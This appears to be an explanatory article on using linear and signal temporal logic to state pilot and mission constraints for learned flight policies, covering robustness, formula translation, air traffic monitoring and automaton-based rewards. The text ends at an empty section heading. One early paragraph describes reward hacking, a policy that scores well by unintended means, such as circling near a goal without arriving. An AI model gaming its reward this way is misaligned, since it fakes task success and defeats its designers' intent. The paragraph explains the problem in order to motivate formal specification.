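# Temporal-Logic Specifications as Pilot and Mission Constraints on Learned Flight Policies

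## What are learned policies, traces and temporal logic?

A flight policy is a rule for choosing an aircraft's next action from its current observations. In a conventional autopilot, engineers write that rule as equations and tune the constants. A learned flight policy is usually a neural network, a function with a very large number of weights set by training. Its inputs may be altitude, airspeed, position or camera images, and its output may be a throttle setting, a turn, or a short sequence of movement commands. The aircraft carries out the output, observes again, and the loop repeats. *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses such a policy for a simulated quadcopter. The policy takes in the drone's observations and a written instruction, and outputs a batch of actions at a time.

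Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating what must hold, and when, as a system runs. Computer scientists first used it to reason about programs, and researchers now also use it to state what a learned policy must and must not do.

In flying, such requirements start as directives, which a pilot, mission commander or controller states in ordinary words. For example, a mission commander might say, "stay at or above 3,000 feet until past the ridge, reach holding point H within five minutes, never enter area R". (A holding point is a place where aircraft wait, usually by circling.) This directive contains a temporary minimum altitude, a deadline and a prohibition. Whether the aircraft complies with all three depends on the whole flight, not on any single instant.

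### Training by reward, and why a reward is a poor rule

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator, because early attempts crash. After each action the simulator returns a number, the reward, which it computes from the aircraft's state and action by a formula that a designer wrote. The designer might award points for closing on H and deduct points for fuel. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that actions which led to higher totals become more likely, and it repeats this over a great many flights. The quantity it tries to make as large as possible is

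`J(π) = E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … )`

where π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over chance events such as wind, and γ is a discount factor, typically a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

That sum contains rewards and penalties but no strict rules. Suppose, leaving the discount out, that a flight earns 500 points on reaching H, loses 1 point for each second in the air, and loses 2 more for each second below 3,000 feet before the ridge. The route over the top takes 280 seconds and scores 500 − 280 = 220. A route through a low gap takes 200 seconds, 30 of them below 3,000 feet, and scores 500 − 200 − 60 = 240. Training therefore favours the route that breaks the 3,000-foot minimum. Raising the penalty from 2 points to 3 would reverse the order (210 against 220), but only for this ridge and this wind. On a day when the gap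 saves enough extra time, 3 points is again too little.

A second difficulty is that compliance can depend on the aircraft's history. An aircraft that crosses the ridge, turns back and descends to 2,600 feet on the near side has not violated the altitude floor, because the floor stopped applying at the crossing. An aircraft at the same position and altitude that never crossed has violated it. A reward that depends only on present position and altitude is the same for both.

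In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey of work on robots generally, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that rewards without guarantees can produce unsafe behaviour through reward hacking. In reward hacking, a policy scores well by means its designer did not intend. For example, a policy that earns points for each second spent near H may circle just outside it and never arrive. Manganaris and colleagues also argue that rewards are not expressive enough to define tasks that extend over time formally and concisely. This second criticism is fair for rewards that depend only on the current state, but weaker for rewards with some memory of the flight so far. Several methods that start from temporal logic still train by reward, and use an automaton built from the formula to supply that memory.

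Violations can be counted only once compliance is defined, and giving the policy its directive in plain English doesn't define it precisely either. Wang and colleagues argue that some requirements are hard to express and evaluate precisely in natural language. In their example, a drone must circle a table. A good policy may do so and still come closer than the operator wanted, or return to base too late.

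### Propositions, traces and linear temporal logic

The smallest unit of the formal version is the proposition, a statement that is either true or false at a given moment, such as "the aircraft is inside area R." *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) calls a proposition atomic if its truth does not depend on whether any other proposition is true, so "the light is green" is atomic but "the light is green or red" is not.

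Four atomic propositions cover most of the directive: `high` (at or above 3,000 feet), `past` (beyond the ridge), `atH` and `inR`. A labelling function takes each state of the aircraft and returns the set of propositions that are true in it. A trace is the time-ordered record of a flight against which one judges a formula. For a logic of propositions it is simply the sequence of those sets. Here is an invented flight with one entry a minute:

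| Minute | Altitude (feet) | True propositions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,400 | `high` |
| 1 | 3,150 | `high` |
| 2 | 3,040 | `high` |
| 3 | 3,200 | `high`, `past` |
| 4 | 2,600 | `past` |
| 5 | 2,500 | `past`, `atH` |

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines propositions with the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and adds operators that refer to later points in the trace. Its use for specifying systems goes back to Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, who adapted a logic of tenses to the problem of proving programs correct. He was interested in programs such as operating systems, which are supposed to keep running and respond to requests, so that the older idea of correctness (the right answer when the program stops) did not fit them. His system had two basic operators, F and G. The usual modern list is longer:

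- **Always**, `G p`: p holds now and at every later moment. "Never enter area R" is `G ¬inR`.
- **Eventually**, `F p`: p holds now or at some later moment. `F atH` means that the aircraft gets to H, however long it takes.
- **Next**, `X p`: p holds at the following step. `alert → X climb` means that if the low-altitude alert is on at this step, the aircraft is climbing at the next.
- **Until**, `p U q`: q holds now or at some later moment, and p holds at every moment before that. `high U past` means that the aircraft passes the ridge and keeps to 3,000 feet or more up to then.
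- **Weak until**, `p W q`: as for until, except that q need never come. If it never does, p must hold throughout. An aircraft that turns for home before the ridge and stays high satisfies `high W past` and violates `high U past`.

The flight in the table satisfies `high U past` because `past` first holds at minute 3 and `high` holds at minutes 0, 1 and 2. The descent at minute 4 doesn't change this, but it would violate `G high`, which requires the aircraft to stay above the floor for the whole flight.

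Temporal operators can be nested, and their order changes the meaning. `G F atH` means that at every moment the aircraft is at H or will be there later, so it keeps returning, as on a patrol. `F G atH` means that the aircraft eventually stays at H forever. `G (call → F climb)` means that every call from the controller is eventually followed by a climb. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues build the language from "not", "or", "next" and "until", and derive the other operators from these. They define "eventually p" as "true until p", and "always p" as "not eventually not p".

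One convention that can change a verdict is whether "p until q" requires p to hold at the moment q becomes true. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues require p only at the steps before then. Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, introduce until with a version that also requires p at that moment, and they note that variants differ. If an aircraft has been high enough at every earlier step but is at 2,990 feet, below the required altitude, in the sample in which it passes the ridge, the first version counts the flight as compliant and the second does not.

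The other convention is needed because the standard definitions apply to infinite sequences, while flight records end. Bartocci and colleagues adapt the definitions to finite records by counting an "eventually" as satisfied only if the event occurs before the record stops, and an "always" as satisfied if no violation occurs in the record. So a log of the flight above that stopped at minute 4 would fail `F atH`, although the aircraft was a minute away. Some monitoring systems avoid this by returning a third verdict, inconclusive.

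### Signal temporal logic: thresholds and time windows

LTL describes the order of events but not the time between them. Pnueli deliberately set aside questions such as whether a system responds within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds, and "within five minutes" is a requirement of the same kind. LTL can still express it with the next operator, by requiring `atH` now, or at the next step, or at the one after, and so on. At one sample per second, that formula covers 300 steps, and it has to change whenever the sampling rate does.

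*Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL) for specifying properties of continuous signals. A signal is a quantity measured over time, such as altitude. STL differs from LTL in two ways, which Bartocci and colleagues describe as independent extensions.

The first is that STL uses numerical comparisons where LTL has only propositions. For example, STL replaces the proposition `high` with `h ≥ 3000`, where h is the altitude in feet. Any function of the aircraft's state can appear on the left-hand side. Wang and colleagues write obstacle clearance as the distance to the obstacle minus the required margin, and this difference must not be negative.

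The second is that temporal operators carry a window. `F[0, 5 min] atH` is true if the aircraft is at H at some instant between now and five minutes from now. `G[0, 60 s] (h ≥ 3000)` is true if the altitude is at least 3,000 feet at every instant of the next 60 seconds. Windows run from the moment at which one evaluates the operator, so a nested formula can start a fresh clock on each event. With

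`G (alert → F[0, 30 s] G[0, 120 s] (h ≥ 3000))`

each low-altitude alert starts a 30-second period, and at some point within it the aircraft must begin at least two minutes at or above the floor.

STL has no next operator because its time is continuous, so no instant has an immediate successor. An aircraft's log is a list of samples, and many of the learning methods evaluate STL on samples, so the difference between continuous and discrete time is smaller in practice than in theory.

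### Safety and liveness

Researchers sort temporal rules into two kinds. Informally, a safety rule requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness rule requires that something good eventually happens. Unlike in aviation, a safety rule here need not concern risk, so "Never switch on the landing lights" is a safety rule even if no one is in danger.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a safety rule as one whose every violation happens at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair it. `G ¬inR` is a safety rule because once the aircraft has been inside area R, nothing it does later changes the verdict. A liveness rule is one that no finite record can violate, because some continuation would always satisfy it. `F atH` is a liveness rule because the aircraft might still reach H, however long it has wandered. A continuation can be any sequence of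 states, including ones that no aircraft could fly. By this definition, an aircraft with empty tanks 100 miles from H has not yet violated `F atH`, so the verdict is of little use to a dispatcher.

Adding a deadline turns a goal such as "reach H" into a safety rule. If the aircraft has not reached H when its five minutes run out, the failure is final and has a definite time. The prohibition on area R is also a safety rule. The altitude floor, `high U past`, is a mixture. Its safety part is "never below 3,000 feet before passing the ridge", and its liveness part is "pass the ridge eventually". Weak until keeps only the safety part. Alpern and Schneider give until as their example of a property that is neither safety nor liveness but combines a safety property with a liveness property, and they prove that every property can be split into two such parts.

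The directive therefore consists entirely of safety rules if the commander would accept an aircraft that stays high and never crosses the ridge. An onboard monitor could detect any breach at a definite moment. Detecting a breach early enough to prevent it is much harder, particularly for the deadline, which may become impossible to meet long before it expires.

### Robustness

A true-or-false verdict is the same for a flight that clears the floor by 5 feet and one that clears it by 500. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) proposed a way to measure the difference in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, developing an idea from an earlier paper of theirs. They compare two signals under the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". Both satisfy the rule, but one does so only narrowly and fails when a little random noise is added.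 Their robustness degree is the size of the disturbance that a signal can absorb before the verdict changes. They worked with metric temporal logic, which is closely related to STL and has time windows but no built-in numerical comparisons. Researchers now use the same construction for STL.

In STL, robustness is a signed number, positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. One computes it from the inside of the formula outwards:

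- For a comparison such as `h ≥ 3000`, take the value minus the threshold.
- For "not", change the sign.
- For "and", take the smaller of the two numbers; for "or", the larger.
- For "always", take the smallest number in the window; for "eventually", the largest.

The last two rules follow from the ones for "and" and "or", because "always" is an "and" over all the moments in the window and "eventually" is an "or" over them.

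The clause `G[0, 60 s] (h ≥ 3000)` requires an aircraft to stay at or above 3,000 feet for 60 seconds. Its robustness is the minimum of h − 3,000 over that time. If the aircraft starts at 3,120 feet, sinks to 3,040 at its lowest and ends at 3,090, the robustness is 3,040 − 3,000 = +40. If its lowest altitude is instead 2,980 feet, the robustness is −20, regardless of the rest of the minute. A robustness of +40 means that any other flight whose altitude always differs from this one by less than 40 feet also satisfies the clause. So if these altitudes were measured by an altimeter that is never off by more than 30 feet, the aircraft must have stayed above 3,000 feet.

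The margin also helps with gaps between samples. Fainekos and Pappas give conditions under which the samples are enough to determine whether the continuous flight satisfies the specification. The main idea is that the signal must not be able to change by more than the margin between samples. If the aircraft never descends faster than 1,500 feet a minute (25 feet a second) and the log has an entry every second, a margin of +40 feet at the samples rules out a dip below the floor between them, but a margin of +10 feet does not.

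*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states the general guarantee that a robustness above zero implies satisfaction and a robustness below zero implies violation. This guarantee does not cover a robustness of exactly zero. For example, a flight whose lowest point is exactly 3,000 feet complies with "at or above 3,000 feet", yet its robustness is 0. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) equates satisfaction with a robustness above zero, so the same flight fails under that definition.

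Robustness can also understate the true margin for formulas with several parts. The formula "above 3,000 feet or below 3,500" holds at every altitude, so no disturbance could break it, but at 3,200 feet the rule for "or" takes the larger of 200 and 300 and gives a margin of only 300. Because "always" keeps only the worst instant, a one-second dip to 2,980 feet and a full minute at 2,980 both score −20 against a 3,000-foot floor. Combining clauses with different units causes another problem. If an aircraft clears its floor by 40 feet and area R by 0.3 nautical miles, the rule for "and" takes the smaller number, 0.3, although 0.3 nautical miles is more than 1,800 feet. Whoever writes the specification has to put the clauses on a common scale first, and the choice of scale determines which clause the robustness reflects.

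## How is a pilot's directive written as a formula?

A first translation of the commander's directive ("stay at or above 3,000 feet until past the ridge, reach holding point H within five minutes, never enter area R") has one formula per clause, joined by "and":

`(high U past) ∧ F[0, 5 min] atH ∧ G ¬inR`

This formula looks right, but it settles several things that the English leaves open. The directive is both vague and ambiguous as *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines those terms, because it lacks a detail that the formula needs and has two or more plausible readings.

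### The altitude floor

Weak until, `high W past`, translates the altitude clause better than until, `high U past`, which also requires the aircraft to pass the ridge. An aircraft that stays high but turns back before the ridge, perhaps because of a storm, breaks the until version but not the weak-until version. It fails the directive either way, because H lies beyond the ridge, but with until it breaks two clauses instead of one. A designer who penalises a policy for each broken clause would penalise it twice for one decision to turn back. If H were on the near side, until would require the aircraft to cross the ridge just to satisfy the altitude clause.

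The aircraft that turned back violates even the weak-until formula when it descends below 3,000 feet to land, because it has not passed the ridge. No sensible commander would call this disobedience. Ending the trace when the commander cancels the directive fixes the problem, as does writing `high W (past ∨ cancelled)`.

Specialists sometimes use until where weak until would fit their meaning. Karaman and Frazzoli (2008), in *Complex Mission Optimization for Multiple-UAVs using Linear Temporal Logic*, write "target 2 will not be serviced until target 1 is serviced" as `¬p₂ U p₁`, and explain that this only requires target 2 to come after target 1 if a vehicle services target 2 at all. By their own definition of until, the formula also requires some vehicle to service target 1. Weak until, which they define a few pages earlier as "unless", would match their explanation.

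*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar case from a real aerospace system. While a navigation system uses two inertial modules, it must average their angles "unless the system switches to single module or GPS signal is restored". The paper's reference translation is `G (dual → (average U (single ∨ gps)))`. On the standard reading of until, a flight on which both modules work to the end and GPS never returns violates this formula, even if the system averages correctly throughout. GPT-4o produced `G ((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) → average)`, which that flight satisfies. Ma and colleagues mark it wrong because it drops the until, which is a fair objection, since the formula no longer requires the averaging to continue up to the terminating event. GPT-4o found 98.5% of the propositions in 112 requirements from two aerospace systems but translated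 only 49 of the requirements correctly, so most of its errors lay in how it joined the propositions.

The number 3,000 is also incomplete, because it could mean feet above mean sea level, which a barometric altimeter shows when the crew has set the local pressure, or feet above the ground, which a radar altimeter measures. Over a ridge 2,200 feet above sea level, the first meaning leaves 800 feet of clearance, and the second requires the aircraft to be 5,200 feet above sea level. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), a manual of training rules, attaches "above ground level" or "mean sea level" to many of its altitudes. For training intercepts in cloud, it requires someone to pass a common altimeter setting to all participants before tactical manoeuvring starts, unless they have already briefed it.

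### The deadline and the holding point

"Within five minutes" is ambiguous about when the five minutes start. Suppose the pilot acknowledges the directive 8 seconds after the commander stops speaking, crosses the ridge at 180 seconds and reaches H at 305 seconds. If the five minutes start with the directive, the aircraft is five seconds late. If they start with the acknowledgement, it took 297 seconds and is on time. If they start at the ridge, it took 125 seconds and is also on time. The first reading is `F[0, 300 s] atH`, evaluated at the moment of the directive. The second is `G (acknowledged → F[0, 300 s] atH)`, where `acknowledged` is true only at the moment of the acknowledgement.

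The third is easy to get wrong. `G (past → F[0, 300 s] atH)` restarts the clock at every moment the aircraft is beyond the ridge, so the aircraft would have to return to H at least every five minutes until it came back across the ridge. The correct version, `¬past W (past ∧ F[0, 300 s] atH)`, starts the clock once, at the first crossing.

A worked example from Fang and colleagues shows that a formula can be wrong even after the English requirement has been clarified. The requirement is that if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds, signal x₂ decreases for the next 30 seconds. When their tool asks for the missing details, the user specifies that the decrease is 0.5 and that the 30 seconds start when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The resulting formula, as printed, is `F[10, 150] (x₁ > 0.2) → G[0, 30] (x₂ < 0.5)`. It starts the 30-second window at time 0, although x₁ cannot trigger it before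 10 seconds, and it requires x₂ to stay below 0.5 instead of decreasing by 0.5.

The phrase "at H" is vague. If it means within 1 nautical mile of H, an aircraft that flies straight over H and keeps going complies. If the commander wants the aircraft to hold there, `F[0, 300 s] G[0, 120 s] (dH ≤ 1)`, where dH is the distance to H in nautical miles, requires it to stay within that distance for two continuous minutes. The five-minute limit then applies to the start of the hold, so a monitor may need seven minutes of flight to determine whether the aircraft complied.

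### Area R and the whole formula

"Never enter area R" is the easiest clause to write as a formula, though the writer still has to decide whether R has a ceiling and how much buffer to allow for navigation error. Combining it with another clause can make it ambiguous. "Never enter area R and stay at or above 3,000 feet until past the ridge" could mean `G ¬inR ∧ (high W past)` or `(¬inR ∧ high) W past`, and the second allows the aircraft to enter R once it has passed the ridge. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes a method that keeps such readings separate in a scored list of candidate formulas. The method assumes that the sentence states its time limits explicitly, and the paper evaluates it on only a few case studies.

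With the choices made, the directive becomes

`φ = ((h ≥ 3000) W (x ≥ 0)) ∧ F[0, 300 s] (dH ≤ 1) ∧ G (dR > 0)`

where time 0 is the moment the commander stops speaking, and the trace ends if the commander cancels the directive.

| Symbol | Meaning chosen here | Another meaning the English allows |
|---|---|---|
| h | Feet above mean sea level, by barometric altimeter | Feet above the ground |
| x | Distance beyond the crest, negative before it | Distance beyond the foot of the far slope |
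| dH | Nautical miles to H, at any altitude | Established in the holding pattern |
| dR | Distance outside R's boundary, negative inside | The same, with a safety buffer |

The invented flight from the previous section stayed above 3,000 feet until the crossing and was at H at minute 5, so it satisfies φ with no seconds to spare.

### Where the facts come from

Every proposition or comparison needs a detector, which is an instrument or program that determines whether it is true. For φ these are an altimeter, a position source, a clock and a map showing the ridge, H and R. If a detector is wrong, a correct formula can give a wrong verdict, and nothing in the formula will reveal the error. For example, an altimeter set a tenth of an inch of mercury too high reads about 100 feet too high. An aircraft that is really at 2,950 feet before the ridge then appears to be at 3,050, and the robustness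 of `h ≥ 3000` is computed as +50 instead of −50.

No simple instrument records facts such as whether the pilot acknowledged an instruction or whether a clearance is still in force. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct attempt to obtain such facts automatically, using a runtime monitor. A speech recogniser turns radio calls into text, and a language model turns the text into propositions such as "the controller instructed aircraft a to descend to level l". The monitor combines these with the positions that aircraft broadcast automatically, and checks the resulting trace against temporal formulas.

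### Patterns in controller and pilot rules

Luvini and colleagues found that five formula patterns were enough to express the obligations they took from International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) documents. In each pattern, α and β stand for combinations of propositions, and `F≤δ` means "within δ seconds".

| Pattern | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | `G (α → β)` | An aircraft on a runway has authorization to be there |
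| Bounded response | `G (α → F≤δ β)` | The pilot reads back a descent instruction within 30 seconds |
| Precedence | `¬α W β` | No landing before a landing clearance |
| Pending response | `G (α → ¬X¬(¬α W β))` | The controller does not repeat a descent instruction before the pilot reads back the first |
| Bounded prohibition | `G (α → ¬F≤δ β)` | After a collision-avoidance command to climb, the aircraft does not descend within δ seconds |

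The `¬X¬` in the pending response is a "next" that is true at the last entry of a trace, where an ordinary next is false. Without it, a recording that ended on an instruction would count as a violation. A controller who repeats a call because nobody answered also violates the pattern.

The precedence formula `¬landed W cleared` stays true even if the controller cancels the clearance and the aircraft lands anyway, because one clearance satisfies it for the rest of the trace. An invariant that requires a valid clearance at the moment of landing catches this, provided that some detector tracks which clearances are valid.

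The three clauses of φ fit these patterns. The altitude floor is a precedence rule, since the aircraft may not go below 3,000 feet until it has passed the ridge. The deadline is a bounded response to the directive, and the ban on area R is an invariant. Rules written for pilots often follow the same patterns. The U.S. Air Force manual directs crews of manned aircraft to keep 1,000 feet vertically or 5 nautical miles laterally from a remotely piloted aircraft's expected position until they have radio, radar, data-link or visual contact. If v is the vertical distance in feet and d is the lateral distance in nautical miles, this rule is `(v ≥ 1000 ∨ d ≥ 5) W contact`. After certain evasive manoeuvres in cloud, crews must return to wings level before manoeuvring again. This is a precedence rule that restarts after each such manoeuvre: `G (finished → (¬manoeuvre W level))`.

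Luvini and colleagues report that they found the obligations in the ICAO documents, but only one of the time limits they needed, five seconds to respond to a collision-avoidance command. They chose the 30-second limit for a readback themselves, so a pilot who reads back after 31 seconds violates the formula but no published limit. They point to statistics on pilots' response times as the basis for such choices.

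Their descent example has three entries:

| Seconds | Proposition that becomes true |
|---|---|
| 0 | The controller instructs flight AZA545 to descend to FL120 |
| 8 | The pilot of AZA545 reads back the descent to FL120 |
| 20 | Surveillance shows AZA545 descending |

FL120 is flight level 120, or 12,000 feet on a standard pressure setting. The readback formula is

`G (instructed(AZA545, FL120) → F≤30 readback(AZA545, FL120))`

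At the first entry the instruction is true, so a matching readback must follow by second 30, and it comes at second 8. At the other two entries there is no instruction, so the implication holds trivially and the trace satisfies the formula. A monitor running live would return "inconclusive" until the recording ended, even after the readback, because the controller might repeat the instruction and get no answer. A mistaken readback of FL110 would be a different proposition, so the monitor would report a violation once the 30 seconds had passed.

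The third entry is checked against a second formula, which requires an aircraft to be descending within δ seconds of its pilot's readback. Here the aircraft is descending 12 seconds after the readback. The proposition `descending` is true of any aircraft losing altitude, so an aircraft that descended through FL120 without levelling off would satisfy both formulas. Detecting this requires another rule about the level itself.

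In the first of two tests of the monitor, Luvini and colleagues built 1,495 synthetic situations from 255 real events that trigger one of the formulas, for example by removing a readback or making it half a second late. Of these situations, 664 were compliant and 831 violating, and they covered five of the eight families of rules. The monitor returned the expected verdict in every case. This is good evidence that the program evaluates its formulas correctly, but no evidence that the formulas capture what ICAO means, because the same team wrote both the formulas and the situations.

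The second test used recorded traffic from Allegheny County Airport in Pennsylvania. The researchers annotated the busiest hour of each of three days in 2022 without seeing the monitor's output, and found 12 violations, most of them involving readbacks. The best configuration had a recall of 0.92 (11 of the 12 violations), a precision of 0.79 (about three false alarms) and an F1 score of 0.85. With so few violations, one more miss would have lowered recall to 0.83.

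The results of the same test depended on the detectors. With the formulas and recordings unchanged, F1 ranged from 0.36 to 0.85 depending on which language model parsed the radio calls and whether it reasoned at length first. The model that Luvini and colleagues suggest for live use, because it answers in about 0.3 seconds, scored 0.62. No detector can correct certain errors. For example, the monitor reports a clearance as missing if the controller issued it before the recording began.

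This system monitors pilots and controllers, and none of its tests include a learned policy. Since its formulas refer only to events in a trace, they would apply unchanged to an aircraft flown by a policy, but nobody has yet reported how such an aircraft would score. Luvini and colleagues also replayed two accidents, including the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen, where a controller's instruction conflicted with a collision-avoidance command.

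### Mission formulas for uncrewed aircraft

Researchers had been writing missions for uncrewed aerial vehicles (UAVs) in temporal logic well before learned policies were common. Karaman and Frazzoli's main example is a simulated rescue. Three enemy groups, T1 to T3, surround a friendly unit, and missile sites S1 and S2 protect T1 and T2. The mission is to destroy T3 and either T1 or T2. Four vehicles with different speeds and weapons are available, and the slowest, V4, carries medical supplies. In slightly simplified notation, with T1 standing for "some vehicle has destroyed T1", the core of the formula is:

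- `(F T1 ∨ F T2) ∧ F T3` for the objective;
- `F T2 → F V4atC2`, because if the unit escapes on T2's side, V4 must meet it at landing site C2;
- `¬(V1 or V2 attacks T1) W S1`, because V1 and V2 are vulnerable to site S1, so a vehicle must destroy it first.

The full version also lists which vehicles may not attack which targets, and each prohibition needs its own clause. The printed list repeats two clauses and omits two others, so the formula does not stop V3, which can only destroy missile sites, from being assigned to T2.

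A solver then searches for the plan with the lowest total travel time among those that satisfy the formula. In the first run, it sends V4 alone. When V4's speed drops from 12 to 10 miles an hour and the formula stays the same, the solver instead sends V3 to destroy S1 and then V1 to destroy T1 and T3.

Karaman's 2008 slides from the same project, *Formal Approaches to Mission Planning using Temporal Logics*, contain a mistake with larger consequences. For a second mission, they list the requirement "Do not service T3 unless T2 is serviced". The corresponding part of the formula is `¬T2 U[0, 0.7] (V3 at T3)`, with times in hours, which instead forbids servicing T2 until V3 has serviced T3. In one variant, the planner services T3 at 0.4 hours and T2 at 0.6, so the plan satisfies the formula but breaks the requirement on the ordinary reading of "unless".

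Ordering causes trouble even without such slips. Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu (2014), in *Formal Specification and Synthesis of Mission Plans for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, collected formula patterns for surveillance missions over a road network. Their basic pattern for visiting three waypoints in order is `F (w₁ ∧ F (w₂ ∧ F w₃))`. They point out that a UAV flying w₂, w₁, w₂, w₃ satisfies it, because the formula requires a visit to w₂ after w₁ but does not forbid an earlier one. An operator who wants strict order has to write

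`F w₁ ∧ F w₂ ∧ F w₃ ∧ (¬w₂ U w₁) ∧ (¬w₃ U w₂)`

They also include a rule that no UAV ever enters a restricted operating zone, which is the same as the ban on area R. Their model checks positions every 60 seconds, so at the assumed top speed of 90 km/h, neighbouring points on a road are 1.5 km apart. A UAV counts as entering a zone only if it is at one of the points inside it. If a zone crosses the road between two neighbouring points, a UAV could fly through it and still satisfy "never enter". A finer grid reduces the problem but adds more states to search.

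### What the formulas express badly

LTL and STL formulas divide flights into those that comply and those that do not, so preferences among compliant flights must be expressed separately. Karaman puts them in a cost function with a weight that an operator can adjust between speed and low risk, defined as few vehicle-hours. For the rescue mission, the low-risk extreme sends one slow vehicle and takes 1.92 hours. The fast extreme takes 0.94 hours but uses 2.62 vehicle-hours, and an even weighting takes 1.1 hours and uses 2.0 vehicle-hours. All three plans satisfy the formula. STL's robustness does rank flights, but by their margin from the thresholds, and a commander may not care whether an aircraft clears the floor by 400 feet or 600.

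A formula also doesn't specify which clauses should give way first when no flight can satisfy them all. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) describes a planner that may selectively relax task objectives in that case, so someone has to decide outside the formula which objectives it may relax. Temporal logic can't state a permission directly either. The U.S. Air Force manual allows aircraft to reduce lateral separation to 2 nautical miles after contact. No flight can violate that permission, so a formula can express it only as the end of a stricter rule. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey on automated driving, notes that early work on traffic law used deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions, in which a driver could sometimes violate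 an obligation with justification.

Phrases such as "if practicable" are easy to write into a formula but hard to define. For example, the Air Force manual requires controllers to pass recovery instructions to returning crews "as conditions permit". One can write this as `G ((checkout ∧ permit) → F instructions)`, but the formula needs a detector for `permit`, and the manual does not define one. The manual also states that compliance does not rule out "sound aircrew judgement" in situations it does not clearly define.

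Intent is harder still to formalize, because a trace records only what the aircraft did. The manual requires a G-awareness exercise, a warm-up for high acceleration, whenever the crew of an aircraft that needs G-suits plans to manoeuvre above five Gs or is likely to. The closest formula over flight data is `¬(g > 5) W exercise`. It misses a crew that planned a six-G turn, skipped the exercise and then never made the turn. It also flags a crew that had not done the exercise and unexpectedly had to pull six Gs to avoid a collision. Recording the crew's plan as a proposition would fix the first case, if the crew declares its plan honestly. A learned policy that maps observations straight to actions may have no declared plan to record.

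## How does a formula become an automaton and a training reward?

A monitor can check a finished flight against a formula, but training requires a reward after every action and a policy input that shows which clauses still apply. An automaton, a finite set of states with transitions between them, can supply both.

### Why a policy needs memory

In the first section's example, an aircraft that has crossed the ridge and turned back may descend to 2,500 feet, but one at the same place and altitude that hasn't yet crossed may not. A policy that receives only current observations can't distinguish the two, so it either breaks the rule by descending in the second case or needlessly stays high in the first.

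Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, note that the best policy for an LTL objective generally depends on the history of the run, whereas the current state is enough for an ordinary discounted reward. Feeding the policy the whole flight log would supply the history, but the log grows every second, and the altitude floor depends only on whether the aircraft has crossed the ridge.

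### The automaton for the running directive

Without its five-minute limit, which the next section takes up, the directive is

`(high W past) ∧ F atH ∧ G ¬inR`

The automaton for this formula tracks whether the aircraft has passed the ridge and whether it has reached H. The four combinations give four states, and a fifth covers flights that have already broken a rule.

| State | Ridge passed so far? | H reached so far? | Entries that break the directive |
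|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | No | No | `inR`, or neither `high` nor `past` |
| q1 | Yes | No | `inR` |
| q2 | No | Yes | `inR`, or neither `high` nor `past` |
| q3 | Yes | Yes | `inR` |
| failed | | | None, because the flight has already failed |

The automaton starts in q0 and reads the trace one entry at a time. An entry that breaks the directive moves it to `failed`, where it stays. Any other entry changes a "no" to "yes" for each fact that has just become true, and a "yes" never changes back. A flight satisfies the formula if the automaton ends in q2 or q3, the accepting states.

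In the invented flight from the first section, the automaton stays in q0 for minutes 0 to 2. At minute 3 `past` becomes true and the automaton moves to q1. At minute 4 the aircraft is at 2,600 feet, but the row for q1 has no altitude condition, so the automaton stays in q1. At minute 5 the aircraft is at H and the automaton moves to q3. If the aircraft had descended to 2,600 feet at minute 2, the automaton would have moved to `failed`, and reaching H later would not have changed that.

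State q2 can't occur on this map because H lies beyond the ridge. It appears in the table because the translation uses only the formula, not the map. Replacing weak until with until would change only q2, which would no longer be an accepting state.

Standard software can translate any LTL formula into an automaton, whose size depends on the directive. If the aircraft must visit ten waypoints in any order, the automaton has to track which ones it has visited, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. If the order is fixed, the automaton only has to count the waypoints visited, and 11 states are enough.

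### The product of aircraft and automaton

The usual remedy for the missing memory is to give the policy the automaton's state together with its observations. The usual model of training is a Markov decision process, a set of states and actions in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. If P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the aircraft from state s to state s′, the product of the aircraft and the automaton has states (s, q) and probabilities

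`P×((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), otherwise 0`

Here L is the labelling function, which returns the propositions true in a state, and δ is the automaton's transition rule, as in the table above. The aircraft moves as it did before, and the automaton then reads the new entry.

The training algorithm doesn't need P to use this construction. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) shows how to build a simulator of the product from a simulator of the original system. For each action, the product simulator runs one step of the original simulator, computes the labels of the new state and updates the automaton.

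In the product, the aircraft that has turned back is in (s, q1) and the one that has yet to cross is in (s, q0), so a policy with no other memory can treat them differently. The automaton must therefore run on board during the flight, and its detectors matter as much as a monitor's do. If the position source misses the crossing, the automaton stays in q0 and the policy stays high unnecessarily. If it reports the crossing too early, the policy may descend into the ridge.

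### Reward machines

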